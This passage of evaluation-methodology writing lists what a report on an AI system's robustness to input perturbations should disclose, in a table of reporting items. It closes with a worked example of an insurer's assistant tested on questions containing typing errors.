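Reuel and colleagues recommend that every headline score lead back to the exact benchmark, subset and metric behind it. For a perturbation suite, that trail also has to include the perturber and its strength. A reader needs at least the following:

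| What to state | What the reader can judge |
|---|---|
| System version, settings, prompt, tools, filters and test dates | whether the result applies to the product in use |
| Where the inputs came from and how the tester chose them | whose questions the result represents |
| Perturber, version, strength and seed, and how common the change is in use | whether the changes are realistic |
| Number of pairs that people checked, and how many were invalid | how many failures may be false alarms |
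| Metric, method of extracting answers and error rate of any judge model | whether the scoring is sound |
| Number of source questions and repeats, changes in each direction and confidence interval | whether the effect exceeds chance |
| All scenarios run, and which comparisons the tester chose in advance | whether the report shows only the best results |
| The limit, who set it and when | whether the system passed a test that mattered |
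| Who ran the test and who paid for it | whether the tester had an interest in the result |
| Conditions not tested, and changes that would require a new test | where and for how long the result holds |

The statement "The assistant is robust to typing errors" leaves out how the test was run and what it found. An insurer could instead report that version 3.2 of its assistant answered 600 questions from September's logs, using the live prompt and document search. With one typing error for every ten words, 14 right answers became wrong and 5 wrong answers became right, which lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 2.9). Two experts graded the answers without knowing which questions contained errors, and found 3 invalid pairs in a sample of 100. Before the test, the head of compliance had set a maximum loss of 3 percentage points. The test did not include dictated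 or German questions.
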